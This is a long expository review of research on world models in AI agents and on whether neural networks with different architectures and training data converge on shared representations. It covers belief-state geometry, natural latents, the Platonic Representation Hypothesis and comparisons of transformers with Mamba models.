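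*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower. For the transition with probability 0.5 and the failure rate of 0.1, the error at depth 101 is at most about 0.12, instead of 0.075.

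Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The goal "at most 7 openings in ten pushes" combines 968 different sequences of results, but an observer can offer the agent a choice between just two sequences, such as three openings in a row and one push that fails. With the 70% door, the first has a 34% chance and the second 30%, so a perfect agent chooses the three openings. If the observer changes the first option to four openings in a row, its chance falls to 24% and the agent switches. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

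The theorem also holds under partial observability, where the agent receives only observations that may not identify the state it is in. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually push the door the required number of times. Only its first decision, between the two bets, matters. Cifuentes notes that such an agent could achieve its goal without knowing it.

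This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the world's real states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every observation is the same, an agent can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind those observations. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model whose training rewards depend only on text it can read must model whatever produced the text in order to succeed. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

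### What a perfect predictor has to remember

Most language models are first trained to predict, and a different theory, computational mechanics, applies to prediction. It grew out of research on chaotic systems, and it groups together all histories that imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Each group is called a causal state. A perfect predictor can discard information about which history in a group occurred, but it must distinguish between causal states because their forecasts will eventually differ.

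*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Once a reader knows the current position in the cycle, earlier digits don't help predict what comes next. All histories that reveal the position therefore belong to one of three causal states, one for each position.

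Past observations often leave some doubt about the current state of the environment. Suppose a bus route is either normal or disrupted each day. The bus has an 80% chance of being on time on a normal day and a 20% chance on a disrupted one, and the route has a 10% chance of switching between the two conditions each night. Passengers see whether the bus is on time, but never whether the route is normal or disrupted.

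A passenger with no information first gives the two conditions equal odds. If the bus is on time, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.8$ that the day was normal. The condition may change overnight, so the probability that the next day is normal is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The table continues the calculation.

| Buses so far | Chance the next day is normal | Chance the next bus is on time |
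|---|---|---|
| None seen | 50% | 50% |
| On time | 74% | 64% |
| On time, on time | 84% | 70% |
| On time, late | 43% | 46% |
| Late, on time | 57% | 54% |

The last two histories contain the same buses in a different order but lead to different forecasts, because the more recent bus is better evidence of the current condition. The general rule for updating is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

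where $\eta$ is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities that each state produces the observation $x$ and then changes into each of the others. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For a punctual bus, the numerator is $(0.37, 0.13)$, and dividing by the total of 0.5 gives $(0.74, 0.26)$.

The route has only two hidden states, but longer histories keep producing new beliefs about which one it is in. Each belief gives a different forecast, so each is a separate causal state. Predicting a process can therefore require far more memory than generating it.

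Causal states contain only what affects the data. If two mechanisms always produced the same bus timetable, they would have the same causal states, and a perfect predictor wouldn't need to determine which one produced it. The theory likewise doesn't require a perfect predictor of planetary positions to represent gravity as a force.

### Belief geometry inside transformers

Shai and colleagues draw on a 2001 theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield. It implies that a recurrent network can predict each next token as well as possible only if its memory holds everything from the past that helps predict the whole future. The implication is much less clear for a transformer, which can reread earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues tested it as a hypothesis.

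Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs an ideal observer can reach by updating with Bayes' rule form a fractal within the triangle. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activity to these ideal beliefs, and the points it produced closely matched the fractal.

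Several checks make it unlikely that the fitting procedure created the pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A second process generates two random bits, then a third that shows whether they differ. Many of its 36 beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The distances between beliefs in the transformer's activity matched the ideal distances closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) but matched differences in next-token probabilities poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had therefore kept information about later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one. This information was spread across several layers, and no single layer represented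 it well.

These experiments are small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't change the beliefs inside the network, as researchers did with the Othello board, so they haven't shown that the network uses those beliefs to make its predictions. One researcher has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so perfect prediction doesn't require the linear form, though training tends to produce it.

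Shai and colleagues expect other architectures to learn the same geometry, and they cite a project that found it in recurrent networks. That finding supports the convergence claim for processes simple enough that each network can predict them almost perfectly.

### Dividing the world into parts

A complete belief soon becomes too large to store. Ten bus routes, each normal or disrupted, have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, so a complete belief needs 1,023 numbers. If the routes are independent, a predictor needs only ten numbers, one for each route.

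Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these a network learns. They ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into one token from a set of 432, without indicating which part came from which process. A belief about each process has two dimensions. A complete joint belief would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need ten.

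After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activity, compared with the 135 that the joint belief would have needed. The processes occupied nearly separate directions in that activity. A network wide enough to hold the full joint belief gave similar results, so limited width doesn't explain the small number of dimensions.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who doubts one part of a token must then doubt the other parts too, so the beliefs become linked, and keeping five separate beliefs loses useful information. At every level of noise, the transformer first settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy when there was a lot of noise, but with little noise it kept the simpler, slightly wrong model throughout training.

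This tendency to divide the world into parts could lead different networks to find the same parts. It also shows that a network may ignore real connections that barely affect its loss. Older recurrent networks gave partly similar results, but their activity spread over more dimensions as they got wider, so the tendency may not be equally strong in every architecture.

### Natural latents

Two predictors can agree on every forecast and still use different concepts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. The researcher John Wentworth came to it partly through biology. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalls that biologists say the bacterium *E. coli* keeps an internal model of its surroundings, while their equations contain only simple dynamics. The idea of natural abstractions is that some concepts summarize the world so well that many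 different minds will use them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one model's concept must be present in another. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural for two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
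- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 2,000 times, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the first and second thousand flips. If we know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, we learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition. We can also estimate the bias from either batch, usually to within three percentage points, so the bias rounded to the nearest ten points comes close to meeting the redundancy condition. The full list of results from the first batch is not a natural latent, because nobody can work it out from the second batch.

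Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is natural if and only if she can work it out from any such latent Bob might use.

A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent must determine anything the two batches have in common. Otherwise, the batches would still be informative about each other once his latent was known. Alice's latent can be read from either batch, so it is one of the things they have in common. The converse holds because Bob could use the whole first batch or the whole second batch as his latent, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each batch alone determines her latent.

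The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the concept is whether heads or tails won the majority in the first batch. Before any flips, the majority is uncertain by one bit. Seeing the second batch reduces this to 0.058 bits on average. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is then uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

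However, natural latents don't always exist. Two flips of a coin with an unknown bias are related, since one head makes another more likely. But neither flip reveals the bias, and no other variable meets both conditions. An exact natural latent exists only when each observation reveals some quantity with certainty and that same quantity accounts for everything the two have in common. Temperature comes close for two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium, because either region reveals it and the detailed motions of the molecules in the two regions are otherwise nearly independent.

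Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two observations, and Bob's latent must explain everything that connects those observations. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent is the raw list of a thousand flips, the list determines the bias, but Bob may never have calculated it. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain the connection. Experiments are needed to test whether neural networks do this.

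### Models that have learned slightly different worlds

Two real networks rarely make exactly the same predictions. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether models that behave almost alike must share a structure. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs, so it can be used as a simple mathematical version of a world model. One transducer reduces to another if merging some of the first one's states produces the second without changing the behaviour. For example, a machine that prints 0101 by cycling through four states reduces to one with two states.

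If all models of an environment reduced to the same minimal model, they would share its structure. Earlier work proved that this happens for only some kinds of transducer, and Cifuentes tests each kind with small differences in behaviour.

For ordinary transducers, whose hidden states can be anything, Cifuentes constructs a simple behaviour whose different implementations have no common reduced form, even if the reduction is allowed a large error. Two systems can therefore produce identical data through mechanisms that share no minimal structure of this kind.

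A stronger result holds for predictive transducers, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the history of actions and outputs already gives. The smallest predictive transducer for a given behaviour consists of that behaviour's causal states. Predictive models with similar behaviour have similar minimal structures, but only if their forecasts are close after every possible history, including very rare ones. For example, two models might differ only in what follows an alarm that almost never sounds. Their average predictions would be nearly identical, but their minimal structures could still be very different. This is a serious restriction for networks trained on average loss, which gives rare histories little weight.

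Linear transducers, whose states are lists of numbers that may be negative, give the most favourable result. If the behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, the minimal models of all sufficiently similar behaviours map onto one shared model, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes considers linear transducers the natural choice for neural networks, whose activity is also a list of numbers, and presents the result as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a version of the convergence claim. But the uniform guarantee covers only minimal models, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear transducers inside a modern network.

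### The cost of learning the model

None of these theorems implies that a given architecture will learn its model with a feasible amount of training, or that it will model more than its data and goals require. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder.

A room with 30 light switches that work independently has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible states. One agent might learn a separate table of probabilities for each state, while another learns 30 small models and combines them. If both make the same choices, the theorem about general agents assigns the same world model to each. But the first agent has to experience a billion states to learn it, while the second can learn it from a small fraction of them. The experiments with five hidden processes suggest that transformers tend towards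 the second method, but they don't show how much training a transformer would need to find the parts of a real environment.

Real systems also can't model their environment perfectly. Shai and colleagues infer from their 2024 results that, to reach the lowest possible loss, a transformer needs at least one dimension for each state of the smallest process that could generate its data. For natural language or even a board game, there are more states than the network has dimensions, so it has to compress its beliefs and discard some information. The theory of perfect prediction doesn't determine which information that will be, and two architectures with the same loss could differ in what they discard.

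## Evidence that different models learn the same representations

Theorems such as the one about natural latents show when a translation between two models' concepts must exist, but only experiments can show whether real networks end up alike. Most of these experiments test the proposal in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, and for different tasks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and captions are like the shadows, and a good enough model can infer what cast them.

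Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but one that must also name animals and judge distances has far fewer options. The second is that large networks have more capacity, so if a best representation exists, two large networks can both come close to it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations. The third is that networks tend to find simple solutions, even though a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to get stronger with size.

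These arguments explain why the range of possible representations might shrink, but not why it should shrink to one. The argument from capacity assumes that a single best representation exists, which is much of what the hypothesis claims.

### Representations based on what occurs together

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. A network learns by contrast, meaning that it sees pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together from those picked at random. The best possible network then gives each observation $a$ a list of numbers $f(a)$ such that

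$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

The left side is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. Suppose snow and skis each appear in 1% of moments and appear together in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01%. They appear together 50 times as often, so their pointwise mutual information is $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$.

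In this world, images of snow and skis occur together exactly as often as the words for them do. A network trained on images and a network trained on text therefore learn the same table of dot products, so their lists of numbers can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

The proof covers contrastive learning, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token. Real observations also lose information. Huh and colleagues point out that words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no image clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the representations of two signals to match only to the extent that the signals share information.

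In a small test on real data, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the result with the arrangement of colours inside language models trained on text. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

### Comparing neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks' activity number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and their entries have no common meaning. They can compare which items each network places close together. Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity does this by finding the $k$ closest items to each of $n$ items in both models, and averaging the share that the two models have in common:

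$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

$N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in models A and B. The table gives an invented example with five items and $k = 2$.

| Item | Closest in a vision model | Closest in a language model | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, sofa | 1 |
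| Sofa | car, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| Car | sofa, dog | dog, cat | 1 |

The models share seven neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.7. That is only 0.2 above the average for unrelated models, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove is $k/(n-1)$ in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Here that average is 2/4, or 0.5. In the main experiments, where $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$, it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

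### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared how 78 vision models represent 1,000 photographs of places, and tested how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could do well. The representations were more similar among models that did well on more tasks than among weak models. This may be partly because the strong models had more in common in their design and training. Seventeen of the 78 were vision transformers and the rest were convolutional networks, many of them small and trained on artificial images.

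Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They showed the images to the vision models and gave only the captions to the language models. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models.

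The similarity reached only 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten closest neighbours in one model were also among its ten closest in the other. This is still about 16 times the chance level, so the two kinds of model have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that some of the gap comes from what short captions leave out.

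### Translation without paired examples

Computing a similarity score requires knowing which caption belongs to which image. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such pairs in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They used text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They gave two of these models different sets of a million passages, then trained a translator, vec2vec, to convert one model's embeddings into the other's. The translator never saw embeddings of the same passage from both models.

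The translator converts embeddings from both models into a common intermediate form, and from there into either model's own form. Its training combines several objectives. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. An embedding translated into the other model's form and back should match the original. Two embeddings that were similar before translation should be about as similar afterwards. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of these objectives, accuracy on the pair of models they tested fell from 91% to zero.

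A passage's translated embedding counted as accurate if the closest of 8,192 embeddings in the other model belonged to the same passage. For models built on different pretrained networks, this happened 82% to 100% of the time, compared with about 0.01% by chance. Their translations scored between 0.74 and 0.87 on a measure where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The highest score in these tests, 0.92, is less informative because it comes from two models built on the same pretrained network, whose embeddings already matched perfectly by the closest-passage test without translation.

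This is stronger evidence than a similarity score. The method is like matching two unlabelled maps of a city by their street layouts, which works only if the layouts are very similar and distinctive enough to fit together in one way. The result also means that someone who steals a database of embeddings could learn about the texts behind them. In a test on 50 company emails, Jha and colleagues recovered some information from as many as 80%, depending on the pair of models.

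The method was much less reliable on unfamiliar data. On medical records, accuracy for models built on different networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which had trained on images as well as text. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Their "strong" version of the hypothesis covers only models with the same training objective and kind of data. All the text models they tested are transformers, so the result provides little evidence about other architectures.

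Researchers have done similar work with images and text on a smaller scale. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes how Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model with a language model without paired examples, then used the match to sort images into ten categories. They sorted 51% of the images correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

### Why large networks can look alike by accident

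Gröger and colleagues found two ways in which larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

A model's width can inflate some similarity scores. Measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the similarities between every pair of items in one model with those in another. Unrelated networks resemble each other slightly by chance, and on CKA this resemblance grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Nearest-neighbour scores largely avoid the problem because their chance level depends only on the number of neighbours, $k$, and the number of items, $n$.

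Depth can also inflate similarity scores when a researcher compares every pair of layers and keeps only the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances to match by luck.

A permutation test corrects for both:

1. Calculate the scores for all pairs of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
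2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, then find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling 200 times to see what scores arise by accident.
4. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled ones in order, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold $\tau$. Unrelated models exceed it at most 5% of the time.
5. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below the threshold.

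If two wide, deep networks score 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, for example, the corrected score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. Before the correction, CKA rose steadily with the language model's ability, and the correlation was 0.86. The correction reduced the correlation to 0.45, and other measures of overall arrangement fell in the same way. The correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. Comparisons between language models and models trained on video showed the same pattern.

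The representations of more capable models are more alike in which items are close together. There is little evidence that they are also more alike in the overall arrangement of items, or even in the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

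### Larger and less closely matched datasets

Even agreement about neighbours may be less detailed than it seems. In a set of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched up to 15 million images and captions instead. In a set that large, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption that names the same model of car. The similarity between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

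Finding the same ten neighbours is much harder among 15 million items than among 1,024, yet pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept stable scores when the dataset grew in the same way. The score between images and text fell when models had to match ten neighbours, but it held up when Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% of items, or 150,000 at the largest size. Vision and language models thus seem to agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

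This also affects the Aristotelian version. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten closest neighbours are the closest 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that remained after the correction is agreement about broad categories.

The original dataset also had only one caption for each image, whereas a real scene can be described in many ways. Scores fell further when Koepke and colleagues allowed several captions per image. Some of this loss may come from the captions and not the models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates the two effects by writing a form of CKA as the similarity between average representations of each scene, multiplied by factors for how reliable each kind of data is. If that similarity were 0.6 and the reliability factors multiplied to 0.5, the measured score would be 0.3. How consistently language models represent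 different captions of the same scene also varies between models and changes with size. A rising score could therefore partly mean that larger models are less sensitive to wording.

Researchers disagree about whether newer models are still converging. Koepke and colleagues report that the rise in similarity levels off for recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared the MMLU scores of 21 language models with the models' similarity to a recent vision model, and found that whether convergence continues depends on the captions.

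| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short, written by a model | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The first correlation could easily be due to chance. The last row suggests that accuracy and relevance matter more than length. Similarity was also strongly related to scores on a science exam. It was not significantly related to scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, although Huh and colleagues had found a relationship there. Similarity to a vision model may therefore reflect knowledge about the visible world rather than general ability.

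With good captions, the similarity between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3, which was higher than the similarity between the image and text halves of CLIP, which had trained on matched images and captions. Two models trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items, so their results can't be used to answer the objection that the models agree only about broad categories.

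In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) doubt that more scale will close the gap between vision and language representations. They report that no linear mapping fully aligns existing ones, and they trace this to the data, which would make the mismatch permanent. The mismatch also affects systems that combine a vision model with a language model, which fail at some tasks that people find simple and fail less often when their parts are better matched. If Gideoni and colleagues are right, networks trained on different kinds of data will share only part of their representations, however large they become.

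### World models that predict the results of actions

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether dynamics models become similar too. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, each model had a fixed image encoder and a transformer predictor, which here had six layers. The encoders included several that were trained differently and an older convolutional network, ResNet. The researchers trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and pushing a block.

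After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less similar to one another than their encoders were. By the tenth pass their similarity had often risen again, especially among those with vision-transformer encoders, so training on the same task seems to have made them more alike. The predictor with the ResNet encoder stayed different. Poor performance can't fully explain this, because in one maze it was still the least similar to the others even though it reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the four versions that used DINOv2, a family of vision transformers.

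Li and colleagues also tested whether one network could use another's representations. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. In the easier maze, these combinations succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In a harder task, combinations of the two best models succeeded 62% and 64% of the time, compared with 86% and 90% for the originals. When the weakest of the three models supplied the first half, success fell to 2% or less.

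This is good evidence that competent models can learn interchangeable representations of how a scene changes. But every predictor was the same kind of transformer, and only the encoders had different designs. Similarity also didn't keep rising steadily when Li and colleagues trained the models for longer.

### Human brains

If models' representations converge because they reflect the same world, brains should share them too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore predicts that a model's representations will resemble brain activity more closely if the model is larger, or is trained on more tasks or on several kinds of data.

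Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, first asked whether people's brains resemble one another as text models do. They used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them several times. For each person, they trained an encoder to give similar embeddings to scans from repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then looked for a rotation that would turn one person's embeddings into another's, using no photographs that both people had seen.

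The test used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. After one person's embedding was translated, the closest embedding from another person belonged to the same photograph 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. On average, the right photograph ranked 2.11 out of 515. A method that learned from shared photographs did only a little better, with 89% accuracy.

Artificial networks matched the brains less well. The best vision model identified the right photograph 51% of the time, even with paired examples and a flexible linear mapping. The best result was 29% when the mapping was restricted to a near-rotation. Vision models therefore contain much of the information in these brain responses but arrange it differently.

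The impressive agreement between people has possible explanations other than the structure of the world. All eight people have the same kind of visual system, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues processed the data from every brain with the same encoder design, which may have made the results more alike.

### Shared reality or shared records

The same doubt applies to artificial networks, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about. Ramidi and Scharp use dragons as an example. In an English text model, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese words are arranged the same way. Pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Dragons don't exist, so the models must have got this shared structure from human stories and art.

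Some descriptions of real things also depend on our senses. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. If different models represent "hot" and "cold" similarly, the similarity may reflect human senses as much as the water itself.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that different models share a structure. They take no position on whether the shared part is growing, describes the world accurately or is becoming more accurate. They reject only the claim that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. The shared structure could instead come from human brains, conditions on Earth or the methods that produce embeddings. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that think like people and prefer designs that suit existing hardware.

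*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a different problem, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose part of a network becomes active in response to images of dogs, and sometimes to images of horses in bad light. The activity could represent "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse" every time. Similarity scores can't settle which, because two networks that confuse the same animals would get the same score either way. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the activity, as the experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal board did.

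The best reply is a more modest claim. Landau and Keren note that the hypothesis can also mean that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. Huh and colleagues allow for this reading, in which the pattern of observations is itself the "reality". Dragons are then not a counterexample, because the stories people tell about them are part of what produces the data. But this version no longer implies that the models have discovered how the world works independently of people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still disagree about what the representations are converging to.

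Human records also reflect the physical world. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which a program used the chemical features of molecules to predict how people describe their smells. It scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so even subjective descriptions contain information about the things they describe. A model that learns from many such records could learn much about the world, along with the particular way people categorize it. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare models trained on human records with models trained on measurements that people had not selected or described.

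## Whether convergence makes the architecture unimportant

If different networks end up learning much the same thing, it may not matter much which of them a company trains. The argument runs as follows:

1. The world has a structure that every good predictor must capture.
2. Transformers capture more of this structure as they grow.
3. Another design would therefore only reach the same model of the world at a different price.
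4. Transformers are therefore not a dead end.

### Who argues this

Huh and colleagues come close to the third step. They write that their arguments are "roughly in line" with the claim that scale is all anyone needs, because representations converge as parameters, data and computation grow, whatever the other design choices. However, they call scaling "sufficient, but not necessarily efficient", because some methods use these resources much more efficiently than others. They add that a method must also meet some general requirements, such as getting closer to the right answer as its data grow.

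James Betker, then at OpenAI, went further in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (posted as jbetker, 2023). He reported that almost any large enough model, trained for long enough on the same data, "converges to the same point". For example, he said large convolutional image generators produce the same images as transformers. He concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that the architecture is only a way to apply computation to that data efficiently. Betker had trained a great many models, but his post contains no measurements, so readers can't tell how similar the images were.

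In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen writes that "even RNNs" (recurrent networks) "probably would've worked" to get GPT-3's results. Several papers had shown that transformers are mathematically close to older designs. Branwen takes this as a sign that transformers succeeded because they train efficiently on current hardware, not because they have a new ability. The essay also quotes DeepMind's Matthew Botvinick, whose team trained agents with a memory by reinforcement learning on related tasks and found that they learned how to learn new ones, whatever their architecture.

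None of these writers derives the fourth step from convergence. Supporters of scaling have to add it themselves.

### What different architectures learn from the same text

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia, a 160-million-parameter transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention layers. Both models had trained on the same text. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to digits or to a particular word ending. For each feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. They then repeated the comparison with the same architecture on both sides.

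| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models with different random starts | 0.76 |
| Two autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore made hardly more difference than retraining the same architecture. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and more complex features matched less well. An autoencoder also finds only some of a model's features, and the ones it misses may differ more between architectures.

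The two models also complete repeated phrases in a similar way. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, both predict "Potter" by storing the earlier pair and looking it up. The transformer does this with two attention heads, while Mamba merges neighbouring tokens and writes the result into its memory one token late.

A larger claim of similarity is much less convincing. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with one of Pythia's. It counts a pair as aligned if the number of tokens that activate both features, divided by the number that activate either, is above 0.35. Two features that each respond to 100 tokens and share 52 of them would pass, since $52/148 \approx 0.351$. The best pair in the study scored only 0.41.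 The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores and did not measure how much overlap would arise by chance when each feature has 32,768 possible partners.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found that transformers and Mamba models place the same tokens close together but arrange their activity differently overall. A single direction dominates a transformer's activity, while Mamba's is spread more evenly across directions. In a hybrid model, each attention layer pushed the activity towards one direction and the following Mamba layers spread it out again. Pythia, a transformer, already grouped tokens similarly to Mamba after about 4% of its training. The agreement is mainly local, as it is for vision and language models once their similarity scores are corrected.

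Architecture also mattered little in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024), which compared 43 language models by how strongly each layer's activity reflects grammatical and lexical features of a sentence, such as its type of relative clause. A model's release date and family best predicted its similarity to other models, and its class of architecture added little. One layer of a Pythia transformer was much closer to a layer of Mamba than to one of Qwen3, a newer transformer. But newer models differ from older ones in many aspects of design and training, so the result doesn't show that design details are unimportant. Scale alone also didn't make the models all converge on the same representations.

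The evidence for convolutional networks is weaker. The 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared differed in their training data as well as their architecture. In the experiments on simulated mazes, the predictor with a convolutional encoder remained the least similar to the others.

### Convergence to the training data

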